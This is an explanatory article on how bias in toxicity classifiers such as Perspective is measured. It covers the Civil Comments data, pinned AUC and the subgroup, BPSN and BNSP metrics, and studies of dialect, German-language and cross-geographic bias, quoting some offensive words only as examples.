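A list of identity terms misses many of the ways people talk about groups. A comment on "same-sex marriage" concerns gay people, and one on "people who do not believe in any god" concerns atheists, but neither phrase contains a term that a template would test. Ordinary test sets of real comments are also inadequate, because too few of their comments mention any one group. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that users found harmless comments with identity terms that got high toxicity scores from an early Perspective model, even though the model had done well on such a test set and Jigsaw had checked its annotators' labels for accuracy. Auditors therefore needed a large collection of real comments labeled with the groups each one mentions.

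### The Civil Comments data

Jigsaw built that collection from the archive of Civil Comments, a commenting system that ran on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017. The makers of Civil Comments published the archive for researchers when they shut the system down, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how Jigsaw had crowd workers rate the toxicity of 1.8 million comments. For 450,000 of these, the workers also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from lists that covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. TensorFlow's *jigsaw unintended bias* includes two further test sets of 97,320 comments each, which bring the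 total to almost exactly 2 million.

The 450,000 comments are not a random sample, because Borkan and colleagues picked some of them with a model that predicted which comments would mention a group, so that raters would see such comments often. This makes it easier to compare groups, but the data cannot show how often people on news sites mention those groups.

| Group mentioned | Comments | Share toxic |
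|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Gay and lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

A comment that mentions a group can be toxic without attacking that group. Comments that mention heterosexual people are nearly three times as likely to be toxic as the average comment, presumably because the subject comes up mostly in arguments about gay people. The labels also don't show who wrote a comment, so the data can test how a tool scores comments about Muslims but not how it scores comments by Muslims.

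### Pinned AUC and its limits

Jigsaw could not use its existing measure because the share of toxic comments differed between groups. Dixon and colleagues had devised that measure for cases like their simulation of comments about tall, average and short people. The simulated model scored comments about short people too high, but ordinary AUC could not show which group was affected.

Their solution, pinned AUC, mixes each group's comments with an equal number drawn from the whole collection and computes the AUC of the mixture. In the simulation, the pinned AUC was 0.84 for both tall and average and 0.79 for short, so it was lowest for the group whose comments were misplaced. The other two scores also fell below the 0.93 that each group had reached on its own, because their mixtures included some of the misplaced comments about short people.

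All five inventors of pinned AUC later helped to write *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), which advises against using it on real comments. A pinned set contains four kinds of toxic-harmless pair, since each text can come from the group or from the general sample, which the paper calls the background. Pinned AUC is therefore a weighted average:

pinned AUC = w₁ · AUC(background toxic, background harmless) + w₂ · AUC(group toxic, group harmless) + w₃ · AUC(group toxic, background harmless) + w₄ · AUC(background toxic, group harmless)

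Each weight is the share of pairs of that kind. If a model scores a group's harmless comments too high, the effect appears mainly in the last term. When half of the group's texts and half of the background texts are toxic, as in Jigsaw's templates, all four weights are 25%. Other proportions change the weights, and therefore the result, even for the same model.

To demonstrate this, Borkan and colleagues randomly deleted half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay", which left 1,136 sentences, two-thirds of them toxic. For the first version of Perspective's toxicity model, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which suggested less bias although the model was the same. In the formula, the deletion reduced the weight of the last term from 25% to 17%.

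Real comments would distort the measure further. With the toxic shares in Civil Comments, the last term would have a weight of about 18% for comments that mention women and just under 10% for those that mention gay and lesbian people. Pinned AUC would thus understate the bias more for the group whose mentions are more often toxic, and a model is also more likely to learn the bias for that group.

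### Subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC

Borkan and colleagues replace the average with its component figures, reporting three for each group. They divide the test data into the subgroup, meaning comments that mention the group, and the background, meaning all other comments. In the abbreviations, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the model has trouble telling them apart.
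- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the group. A low value points to over-flagging of the group.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value points to under-flagging.

Ten invented scores can show how the figures differ:

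| | Toxic comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Subgroup | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.7, 0.3 |

Within the subgroup, both toxic comments score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. For BPSN AUC, the three toxic background comments and two harmless subgroup comments make six pairs. The model ranks five correctly but gives one harmless comment 0.7 and one toxic comment 0.6, so the BPSN AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. All six pairs for BNSP AUC are in the right order, so it is 1. The ordinary AUC over all ten comments is 24/25, or 0.96, which would not raise concern.

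Because of the one misplaced pair, any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment at 0.6 also flags the harmless one at 0.7.

Every pair contains one comment of a fixed kind from the group, so changing the share of the group's comments that are toxic does not change the mix of pair types. For example, randomly deleting half of the harmless sentences with "gay" would leave the BPSN AUC the same on average.

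### The average equality gap

A model can also raise a group's scores without putting any pair in the wrong order. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues compare like with like, toxic comments with toxic ones and harmless with harmless. The average equality gap is

gap = 1/2 − P(a random background comment scores higher than a random subgroup comment),

where both comments are toxic or both are harmless. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5. A value of 0 means that each side is equally likely to score higher, and a positive value means that the subgroup tends to score higher.

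In the example, the toxic comments form six such pairs, and the background comment has the higher score in only one of them (0.9 against 0.85). The gap is 1/2 − 1/6, or 0.33. The gap for the harmless comments is also 0.33, since the background comment has the higher score in only one pair (0.4 against 0.3).

The gap is more sensitive than the AUCs, but a small difference in scores can produce a large gap, because the gap measures how often one group scores higher, not by how much. In one of the paper's simulations, a small upward shift produced gaps of 0.42, near the maximum, while the BPSN AUC was still 0.99 and a single threshold could separate toxic from harmless comments in both groups. In another, the group's scores had the same average as the background's but were more spread out, and neither the gaps nor the AUCs detected the difference. A site with an unusually high or low threshold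 might still treat that group differently.

### Two versions of Perspective compared

Borkan and colleagues applied these metrics to versions 1 and 6 of Perspective's toxicity model. Jigsaw had trained version 6 with extra harmless text containing identity terms, the remedy that Dixon and colleagues had tested. On the template sentences, the improvement was large for the terms that had caused the most trouble:

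| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Gap on harmless sentences, version 1 | Gap on harmless sentences, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about some other group more than half the time. Version 6 put most of these pairs in the right order. But the gap for "gay" hardly changed, and its value of 0.47 means that a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than a harmless background sentence about 97 times in 100. The remedy lowered the scores of harmless sentences with these terms below those of most toxic sentences, but not to the level of other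 harmless sentences. The fault was over-flagging, since subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 and BNSP AUC at least 0.94 for all 20 of the worst-performing terms in both versions.

On real comments, subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC were lower than on the templates and varied more between groups, while BNSP AUC stayed higher, so the models again tended to score harmless mentions too high. The tendency was strongest for comments that mention Black people, gay and lesbian people, or Jews, and weakest for those that mention men, Christians or Asians.

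Version 1 did particularly badly on comments of fewer than 100 characters, where its scores for harmless and toxic comments about gay people overlapped almost entirely. Version 6 did better on these short comments for most groups, but not for Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text. The versions differed much less over comments of all lengths. This is roughly the result to expect, because Jigsaw had concentrated the extra text on short comments, where the training data was most skewed. In its slides, Conversation AI described "real improvement" on the templates and "mixed results" on the real comments.

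Results on real comments cannot be assumed to show the true size of the bias, because these tests lack the control that made templates useful. Two template sentences differ only in the identity term, but a harmless comment about Black people and a toxic comment about a football manager differ in almost everything. Discussions of race may contain more anger, more quoted insults and more nearly toxic remarks.

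Those near-toxic remarks could lower BPSN AUC even for a model that predicts its raters' judgments perfectly. Suppose 45% of raters find a comment toxic. Auditors who use these labels usually count it as harmless, because the share is below one half, but a tool that estimates how many readers will object should give it a middling score. A group with many such comments labeled harmless will then look over-flagged compared with a group whose harmless comments are mostly bland. A low BPSN AUC shows that a site would have trouble choosing one threshold for both groups, but it cannot establish that the group's name caused the problem.

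### The public competition of 2019

Jigsaw released the data through a public competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* dates the launch to April 2019. Entrants had to recognise toxic comments while keeping bias low for nine groups: men, women, gay and lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, Black people, white people, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness.

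Since a contest needs a single ranking, Jigsaw combined the metrics. In MLE-bench's *grade.py*, a later copy of the scoring rule from a collection of past competitions, the overall AUC counts for a quarter of the final score. Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC count for a quarter each, after a power mean has merged the nine groups' values m₁ to m₉:

M = ((m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) / 9)^(−1/5)

The negative power gives low values more influence than an ordinary average would. If eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.80, the average is 0.933 and the power mean is 0.924. That one low value lowers a team's final score by about 0.007 compared with 0.95 for all nine groups. CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019) lists 0.947 for fourth place and 0.942 for 208th, so losing 0.007 would have dropped a leading team more than 200 places.

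More than 3,000 teams entered the contest. According to Conversation AI's slides, the winners used BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, and weighted training comments differently depending on the groups they mentioned. The contest gave researchers a strong reason to reduce the bias, but it is hard to tell from the published scores which groups benefited. A score of 0.947 could come from similar results for all nine groups, or from good results for eight and a bad result for one. Borkan and colleagues had warned that a single metric is likely to hide such differences.

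The metrics are still in use. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) applies all three AUCs and the power mean to language models compressed to use fewer computing resources.

### What Jigsaw reported about its own models

Jigsaw's public reports on bias relied mostly on templates, even after it had the real comments. The sample model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* compared versions 1 and 5 of the toxicity model on template sentences using pinned AUC, which is a sound measure for that kind of data. Version 1 did poorly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 performed much more evenly across the terms. The card warns that its test data "covers only a small set of very specific comments".

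*A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), which introduced Jigsaw's multilingual model, reported the newer metrics on about 2 million template sentences that native speakers had helped to construct in 12 languages. Most values were above 0.7. That is a low threshold, since the 2019 paper described bias as reduced but not eliminated when the BPSN AUC for "gay" in English was 0.84. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower, about as bad as version 1 had been in English.

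The paper also reports a test of the new model on real English comments from Civil Comments. The model classified 94.2% of all comments correctly, but only 82.6% of those in the group on which it did worst. Jigsaw had first trained it further on Civil Comments, so Perspective customers would not necessarily have seen the same accuracy on similar comments.

### Errors that BPSN AUC misses

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found the familiar pattern after fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on 160,000 Civil Comments and testing it on 20,000 others. The overall AUC was 0.940, while BPSN AUC was 0.764 for comments that mention Black people, 0.780 for white people, 0.801 for gay and lesbian people and 0.912 for Christians. Bias against the names of minorities would not explain the low score for white people, so arguments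 about race are probably part of the explanation.

Subgroup AUC was 0.756 for real comments that mentioned Black people and 0.763 for those that mentioned white people, compared with almost perfect scores for every term on Jigsaw's templates. The model had difficulty telling toxic comments from harmless ones even when both mentioned the same group.

Surana then tried a repair related to the competition winners' weighting. It gives more weight in training to rare combinations of group and label, such as toxic comments about Jews. BPSN AUC rose for all eight groups he tested, but so did the share of harmless comments with very high scores, at least for the three groups whose scores he examined in detail:

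| Group mentioned | BPSN AUC, original | BPSN AUC, reweighted | Harmless comments above 0.9, original | Harmless comments above 0.9, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| Muslims | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Gay and lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.0% | 6.4% |

The repair moved the scores of most harmless comments towards 0, which improved the ranking, but it moved a few close to 1. A site that automatically deleted everything above 0.9 would have removed more harmless comments about these groups after the repair than before. But only 129 of the test comments mention gay or lesbian people, and 6.4% of the harmless ones is about six comments.

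AUC also doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between a score and the actual share of toxic comments at that score. Surana sorted the comments into 15 bands by score and averaged the gap between score and actual share, weighting each band by its size. For the original model, this error was 0.010 on background comments, 0.096 on comments about gay and lesbian people and 0.144 on comments about Jews. He treats the difference between groups as a hidden form of unfairness. It may well be unfair, but his figures probably exaggerate the difference. With 83 comments about Jews spread over 15 bands, most bands contain so few that chance alone would produce a sizeable error, even for a perfectly calibrated model. This is hardly a problem for the 18,217 background comments.

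### When the labels are biased

All these measures take the human labels as correct. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant assumption that does not always hold. Their two safeguards are templates whose labels are correct by construction and many ratings for each real comment. Extra ratings cancel out one rater's carelessness but do not correct a prejudice that most raters share.

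The ten invented scores show how such a prejudice can hide a model's bias. Suppose most raters dislike the group and label the harmless comment that scored 0.7 as toxic. The subgroup now has toxic comments at 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 and a harmless one at 0.3. BPSN AUC rises from 5/6 to 1, and subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are also 1. The average equality gaps fall from 0.33 to 0.17. The model's scores have not changed, but its high score for a harmless comment now counts as correct.

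Labels can also make a model look worse than it is. Perhaps the comment scored 0.7 is an insult that only members of the group recognise, and the raters missed it. The model would then be right, and the BPSN AUC of 5/6 would wrongly indicate over-flagging.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Kivlichan, 2022) describes an experiment in which African American, LGBTQ and other American raters labeled the same comments. According to the research list on the Perspective API website, raters' identities had a statistically significant effect on how they labeled identity-related comments. The Conversation AI team had already cautioned on its project page that perceived toxicity may depend on both the annotator and the topic, and that failing to find a bias may only mean that the method failed.

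Some of the 2019 findings are less vulnerable to this problem. Version 6 improved on comments about gay people both in short real comments and in templates such as "I am gay", whose labels don't depend on raters' opinions. The ranking of groups by bias in real comments has less support. On the templates, BPSN AUC for "black" was already 0.99 in version 1, so the poor results for real comments about Black people could come from the model, the topics discussed or the raters.

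## Tests on dialects and on languages other than English

A tool can score the names of all groups alike and still give high scores to one group's dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give two examples from African American English (AAE). Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.95 to "I saw his ass yesterday" and 0.90 to a greeting combining "Wussup" and the n-word. The general American versions, "I saw him yesterday" and "What's up, bro!", both scored below 0.1. AAE speakers regard all four phrases as harmless.

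### How auditors identify AAE

Most dialect audits rely on a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. They matched about 59 million American tweets with census figures on the Black, white, Hispanic and Asian population of the places where people posted them. The model learned which words are typical of each population and estimates how much of a new tweet's language fits each one. Auditors usually count a tweet as African American English (AAE) if the Black share is at least 80%, and as "white-aligned" if the white share is at least 80%.

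The model sorts tweets by their words, so it may partly sort them by profanity. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used it to find users who mostly write in AAE or in white-aligned English. The form of the n-word that ends in "-a" appeared in 2.25% of the AAE users' tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned users' tweets. If the same words lead the model to classify a tweet as AAE and annotators to call it offensive, the comparison will show some link between dialect and toxicity because of how the model sorts tweets.

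Auditors can avoid this circularity by asking authors their race. One collection holds 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 survey participants, of whom 3,184 said they were white and 374 African American. But many Black Americans write in AAE only some of the time, or never, so a comparison by race understates any effect of dialect. In this collection, stated race had a correlation of only 0.21 with the model's estimate of AAE. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The two groups may also write about different things.

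Paired rewrites keep the message the same but can change more than the dialect. "I saw his ass yesterday" differs from "I saw him yesterday" by a swear word as well as by dialect, so either could explain a difference in their toxicity scores. Rewriting by machine also adds errors. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* reports performance gaps in six language models on tasks that included rewriting text into and out of African American Language.

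### Biased labels and the classifiers trained on them

Sap and colleagues began with two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train hate speech classifiers. Thomas Davidson and others had gathered about 25,000 tweets by 2017, using search terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hateful words. Crowd workers labeled these as hate speech, offensive or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and others followed in 2018 with about 100,000 tweets labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

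The estimated probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson tweets and 0.355 with the "abusive" label in the Founta tweets. The correlations with the hate labels were only −0.06 and 0.14, respectively. Annotators were thus much more ready to label AAE tweets offensive or abusive than hateful.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets held back from training. The table gives the share of tweets that each classifier wrongly assigned to a category, with the crowd workers' labels taken as correct.

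| Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson tweets, wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta tweets, wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson tweets, wrongly called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta tweets, wrongly called normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers over-flagged AAE and under-flagged white-aligned English, although the last row of the table includes missed spam. Accuracy alone would not have shown this. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets correctly classified 94.3% of the AAE tweets and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones, because so many AAE tweets in that collection are labeled "offensive". Biased labels can hide a classifier's errors, so the true false positive rate for AAE may be higher than the table shows.

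On new tweets without toxicity labels, the Davidson-trained classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. For the survey participants' tweets, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. This smaller gap would be expected if grouping authors by stated race dilutes the effect of dialect. In both comparisons, Sap and colleagues explicitly assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average.

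They also scored tweets with Perspective in December 2018. Its toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.310 in the Davidson tweets and 0.453 in the Founta tweets. In 100,000 random tweets the correlation was 0.056, and with African American authorship it was 0.042.

Correlations, such as the low figures for random tweets, are a poor guide to how many people a tool affects. Suppose one tweet in ten is in AAE, and a tool flags 4% of those and 2% of the rest. The correlation between dialect and flagging is only 0.04, even though AAE tweets are twice as likely to be flagged. To measure the effect on AAE writers, an auditor would need the share of each group's tweets that score above a threshold, which Sap and colleagues do not give for Perspective.

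### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap and colleagues suspected that annotators misjudged AAE because they saw a tweet's text and nothing about its author. To test this, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate 1,351 tweets from the two collections. A control group of 110 workers saw only the text. Another 143 saw the text and the statistical model's estimate of its dialect, and 81 saw the text and the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. Each tweet got five ratings in each condition.

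| What workers saw | AAE tweet offends me | AAE tweet could offend someone |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Text and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Text and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

The figures are the shares of "yes" answers; workers could also answer "maybe". Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to think that an AAE tweet could offend someone. Only the information about race significantly changed how offensive the workers themselves found the tweets.

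However, the instructions also hinted at which labels to choose. For both treatment groups, they said that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" "are considered harmless" in AAE or when Black people use them. One worked example for the race group was a tweet containing the n-word, attributed to a Black author and marked as not toxic. Some workers may have understood the tweets better, and others may just have followed the hints. Sap and colleagues also raise the possibility that people who know an author's race try not to seem prejudiced. The result is useful to a company that wants fairer labels whichever explanation is right, but these alternatives make it weaker evidence that ignorance of the dialect caused the original labels.

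### Five datasets and two words

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the problem was specific to a few datasets. Besides the Davidson and Founta tweets, they used a dataset that Waseem and Hovy had labeled for racism and sexism, a related one that Waseem had given to feminist and anti-racism activists to label, and one that Golbeck and others had labeled for harassment. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier that adds up weights for words and short phrases. They then ran the classifiers on random samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly write AAE and 14.5 million by users who mostly write white-aligned English.

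They repeated the test on tweets containing the n-word and on tweets containing the b-word, a common insult for women. The table shows how many times as often each classifier applied a label to the AAE users' tweets as to the other group's. A value of 1 means it applied the label at the same rate to both.

| Training data and label | All tweets | With the n-word | With the b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
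| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem, sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Davidson, hate speech | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson, offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Founta, hateful | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta, abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

The disparity persisted when activists labeled the training data. The classifier trained on their labels called 2.3% of the AAE users' tweets sexist, compared with 1.2% of the others. Classifiers trained on each of the five datasets applied at least one label more often to AAE tweets. These five results are less independent than they appear, because the same dialect model sorted the tweets each time, and Sap and colleagues used that model too.

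Davidson and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that the disparities tend to persist when tweets share a keyword. Many do, but most shrink considerably, and those for hate speech with the n-word slightly reverse. Even where the ratio is near 1, a classifier that treats the n-word as toxic mainly affects AAE users, because their tweets contain it fifteen times as often. The classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets put more than 99% of tweets with the word into one of their two toxic categories, regardless of who wrote them.

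The tweets had no toxicity labels, so some of the difference in the first column could reflect a real difference in abuse. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend against using such datasets to enforce rules.

### Grammar or vocabulary

Bias caused by a few rude words is easier to find than bias caused by grammar, as in "he be working", because a developer can search the training data for the words. Figures from Davidson and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much two words contribute. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets called 22.2% of the AAE users' tweets hateful or offensive, compared with 8.4% of the others, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing these words because of them, the n-word would account for about 2.1 points of the gap and the b-word for about 1.2. That leaves about three quarters of the gap for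 other swear words, other features of the dialect, or real differences in content.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested the effect of swear words as a class. They trained one BERT-based classifier on the Davidson collection and another on the Founta collection, then ran both on 50,000 AAE tweets. In about 6,000 of these tweets, they replaced swear words with milder words, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for the n-word.

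| Label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (Davidson) | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Vocabulary matters, but 64.1% is still more than twice the 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets that the same classifier called offensive. Imperfect rewording explains part of the remaining gap. In a check of 50 tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Some of the original tweets may also have been insults. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and confirmed that rewording lowers the rates, but found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the replacement words.

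Harris and colleagues searched the 50,000 tweets for four kinds of AAE grammatical construction. The Davidson-trained classifier labeled as offensive 28.3% of tweets with AAE auxiliary verbs such as "finna" (about to), 27.9% of those with constructions like "he be", and 28.7% of those with words like "ain't". All three rates are close to the 28.5% for the full set. The fourth category, which included double negatives, had only 138 tweets.

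Harris and colleagues infer that these features have little effect. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because every tweet they compared was in AAE. A tweet without "finna" may contain another feature of the dialect that raises its score just as much. To test the effect, they would have needed to compare the tweets with versions in standard grammar that kept the same vocabulary, which they suggest for future work.

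Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, argue that profanity and grammar do not fully explain the toxicity scores of AAE texts. They counted AAE expressions from a dictionary with more than 1,800 entries, then used regression to separate the effect of these expressions on a score from the effects of swear words, parts of speech and other features. Perspective scores rose with the number of AAE expressions in tweets, YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews. For tweets, the regression weight was 0.22 for AAE expressions and 0.86 for swear words, on comparable scales. Excluding texts with swear words did not significantly change the results.

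The dictionary does not seem to pick out AAE very well. The interviews with Black speakers contain 0.96 listed expressions per sentence, and those with white speakers from Ohio contain 0.97. Resende and colleagues report 43% more expressions per film review for speakers they took to be African American, but those reviews are longer, and both groups use 1.03 expressions per sentence. Many entries are evidently words that everyone uses. The regressions show that Perspective's scores are related to something on the list, which may not be the dialect.

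The same difficulty affects their comparison of sentences with similar meanings. Across six tools, three of which measure sentiment instead of toxicity, they looked for pairs in which one sentence scored very high and the other very low. The sentence with the worse score contained more listed expressions in 187 of 243 such pairs from the interviews, and fewer in only 30. But they did not match the sentences for length, and a longer sentence has more room both for listed expressions and for something rude.

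One of their examples isolates spelling fairly well. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. Neither contains a swear word, though a model might classify "fuhgit" as a disguised one. A score of 0.24 is still below any usual threshold.

On this evidence, rude vocabulary is the best-supported cause, but none of these studies tested grammar fairly. Even if vocabulary is the cause, speakers are still affected because of their dialect, since words that offend in one community can be ordinary in another, as with reclaimed slurs.

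### Why debiasing left much of the gap

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried to remove dialect bias from a classifier they had trained on the Founta tweets. In one method, they trained it alongside a simple model whose only input was the estimated dialect. The simple model accounted for whatever dialect alone could predict, so the main classifier was less likely to learn it. They then discarded the simple model. Other methods kept only a third of the training tweets, such as those that were hardest for a classifier to learn, on the theory that classifiers learn shortcuts from easy examples.

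They also tried correcting the labels. They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to rewrite the AAE tweets labeled toxic in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets.

| Training method | False positive rate on AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors | Ratio |
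|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| With dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

The last three columns come from 12,000 tweets by authors who had stated their race. Training on the hardest tweets lowered the false positive rate on AAE but increased the ratio of Black to white authors' flagging rates, because the rate for white authors fell proportionally more. Correcting the labels gave the best result on both measures, but the gap between Black and white authors only fell from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points.

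Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabeling works better than trying to debias a model trained on biased labels. Their reasoning is sound, because a method that rewards a classifier for agreeing with its annotators also rewards it for repeating their mistakes. Their evidence from tweets is weaker, because training on a random third of the data lowered the ratio to 1.60, almost as far as correcting the labels did.

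The rewrites were not always equivalent to the originals either. GPT-3 turned a tweet saying that a man, whom it called by the n-word, "needs anger management" into one about "that guy". The new label therefore depends on the n-word being harmless there, which is plausible but is the point in dispute. Three of the researchers checked 50 corrected labels and agreed with 84% on average. The researchers advise against using machine rewrites in real systems and recommend human rewrites and labels from AAE speakers.

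### German and its translations

Equivalence is a bigger problem when comparing languages, because no text is quite the same in two languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective gave German higher toxicity scores than other languages in three comparisons. Tweets from Austria, Germany and Switzerland had a median score of 0.075, compared with 0.023 for tweets from other European countries, though this difference alone could mean that people in the first three countries write ruder tweets.

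Researchers machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median toxicity score was 0.132 for the originals and 0.012 for the translations. In a sample of 10,000 German tweets, the median difference between a tweet and its translation was 0.085, while Italian tweets and their translations scored about the same. With a removal threshold of 0.7, a site would remove about ten times as many German originals as English translations.

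A translation program may soften insults or fail to recognise slang, which would make the English versions milder. To address this, Nogara and colleagues translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English. They report similar results but give no figures. This is the fairest of their comparisons because the same program produced both versions.

Their claim that the bias is greater for more toxic tweets is less convincing. It rests on a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and the difference between its German and English scores. Nearly all the English scores are close to zero, so the difference is almost equal to the German score, and the two must correlate strongly. Swear words that the program failed to translate would also produce a high correlation.

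They also scored the opening summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles that exist in both languages. The German summaries scored higher, although most scores in either language were very low. Different people write the two versions of an article, so the summaries are not translations of each other, but encyclopedia summaries are unlikely to contain insults in any language.

A handful of values, identical to eight decimal places, also made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from the German-speaking countries, which no difference in manners could explain. Letters such as "ä" were not responsible, since German tweets without them showed the same pattern and Swedish tweets did not. Nogara and colleagues found no particular words behind the pattern and suspect a fault inside the model, but they could not investigate further. Hartmann and colleagues likewise complain that researchers could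 measure Perspective's biases in general but not explain them.

A shift of 0.085 rarely matters to a site with a threshold of 0.7, but it can distort research that compares average scores between countries. Nogara and colleagues cite a study that used Perspective to score Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory and found German messages more toxic than English ones. The tool alone might have produced some of that difference. The tests by Nogara and colleagues ran between September 2022 and December 2023 and covered only the toxicity score, so their result does not extend to the identity attack attribute, which the multilingual HateCheck had tested in German.

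### Local insults in English sentences

Perspective made the opposite error with insults it did not recognize, scoring them too low. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports a score of 0.97 for the English sentence "Motherf\*cker, let it go!" and 0.10 when a Hindi insult of similar meaning replaced the first word. In another pair, "presstitutes", an Indian term of abuse for journalists, scored 0.18, while "prostitutes in the press" scored 0.71.

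The rest of each sentence is the same, so the pairs are close to equivalent if Indian readers find the Hindi word about as offensive as Americans find the English one. However, the pairs test English with a Hindi word in it, which is common on Indian social media, rather than Hindi itself. Jigsaw now lists Hindi and Hinglish among Perspective's languages, so the tool may no longer make this mistake.

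To find such words without knowing them in advance, Ghosh and colleagues used 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they listed the words that were unusually common in tweets that Perspective had scored as toxic. They then replaced "person" in 33 template sentences with the nouns and names from these lists, and grouped words that changed the scores in similar ways.

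In the Indian list, strong English insults raised every sentence to a high score. "Muslim", "Hindu" and "feminist" mainly raised the scores of sentences that had started in the middle of the range. Another group of words barely changed the scores. It included harmless words as well as "congi", an insult for supporters of the Congress Party.

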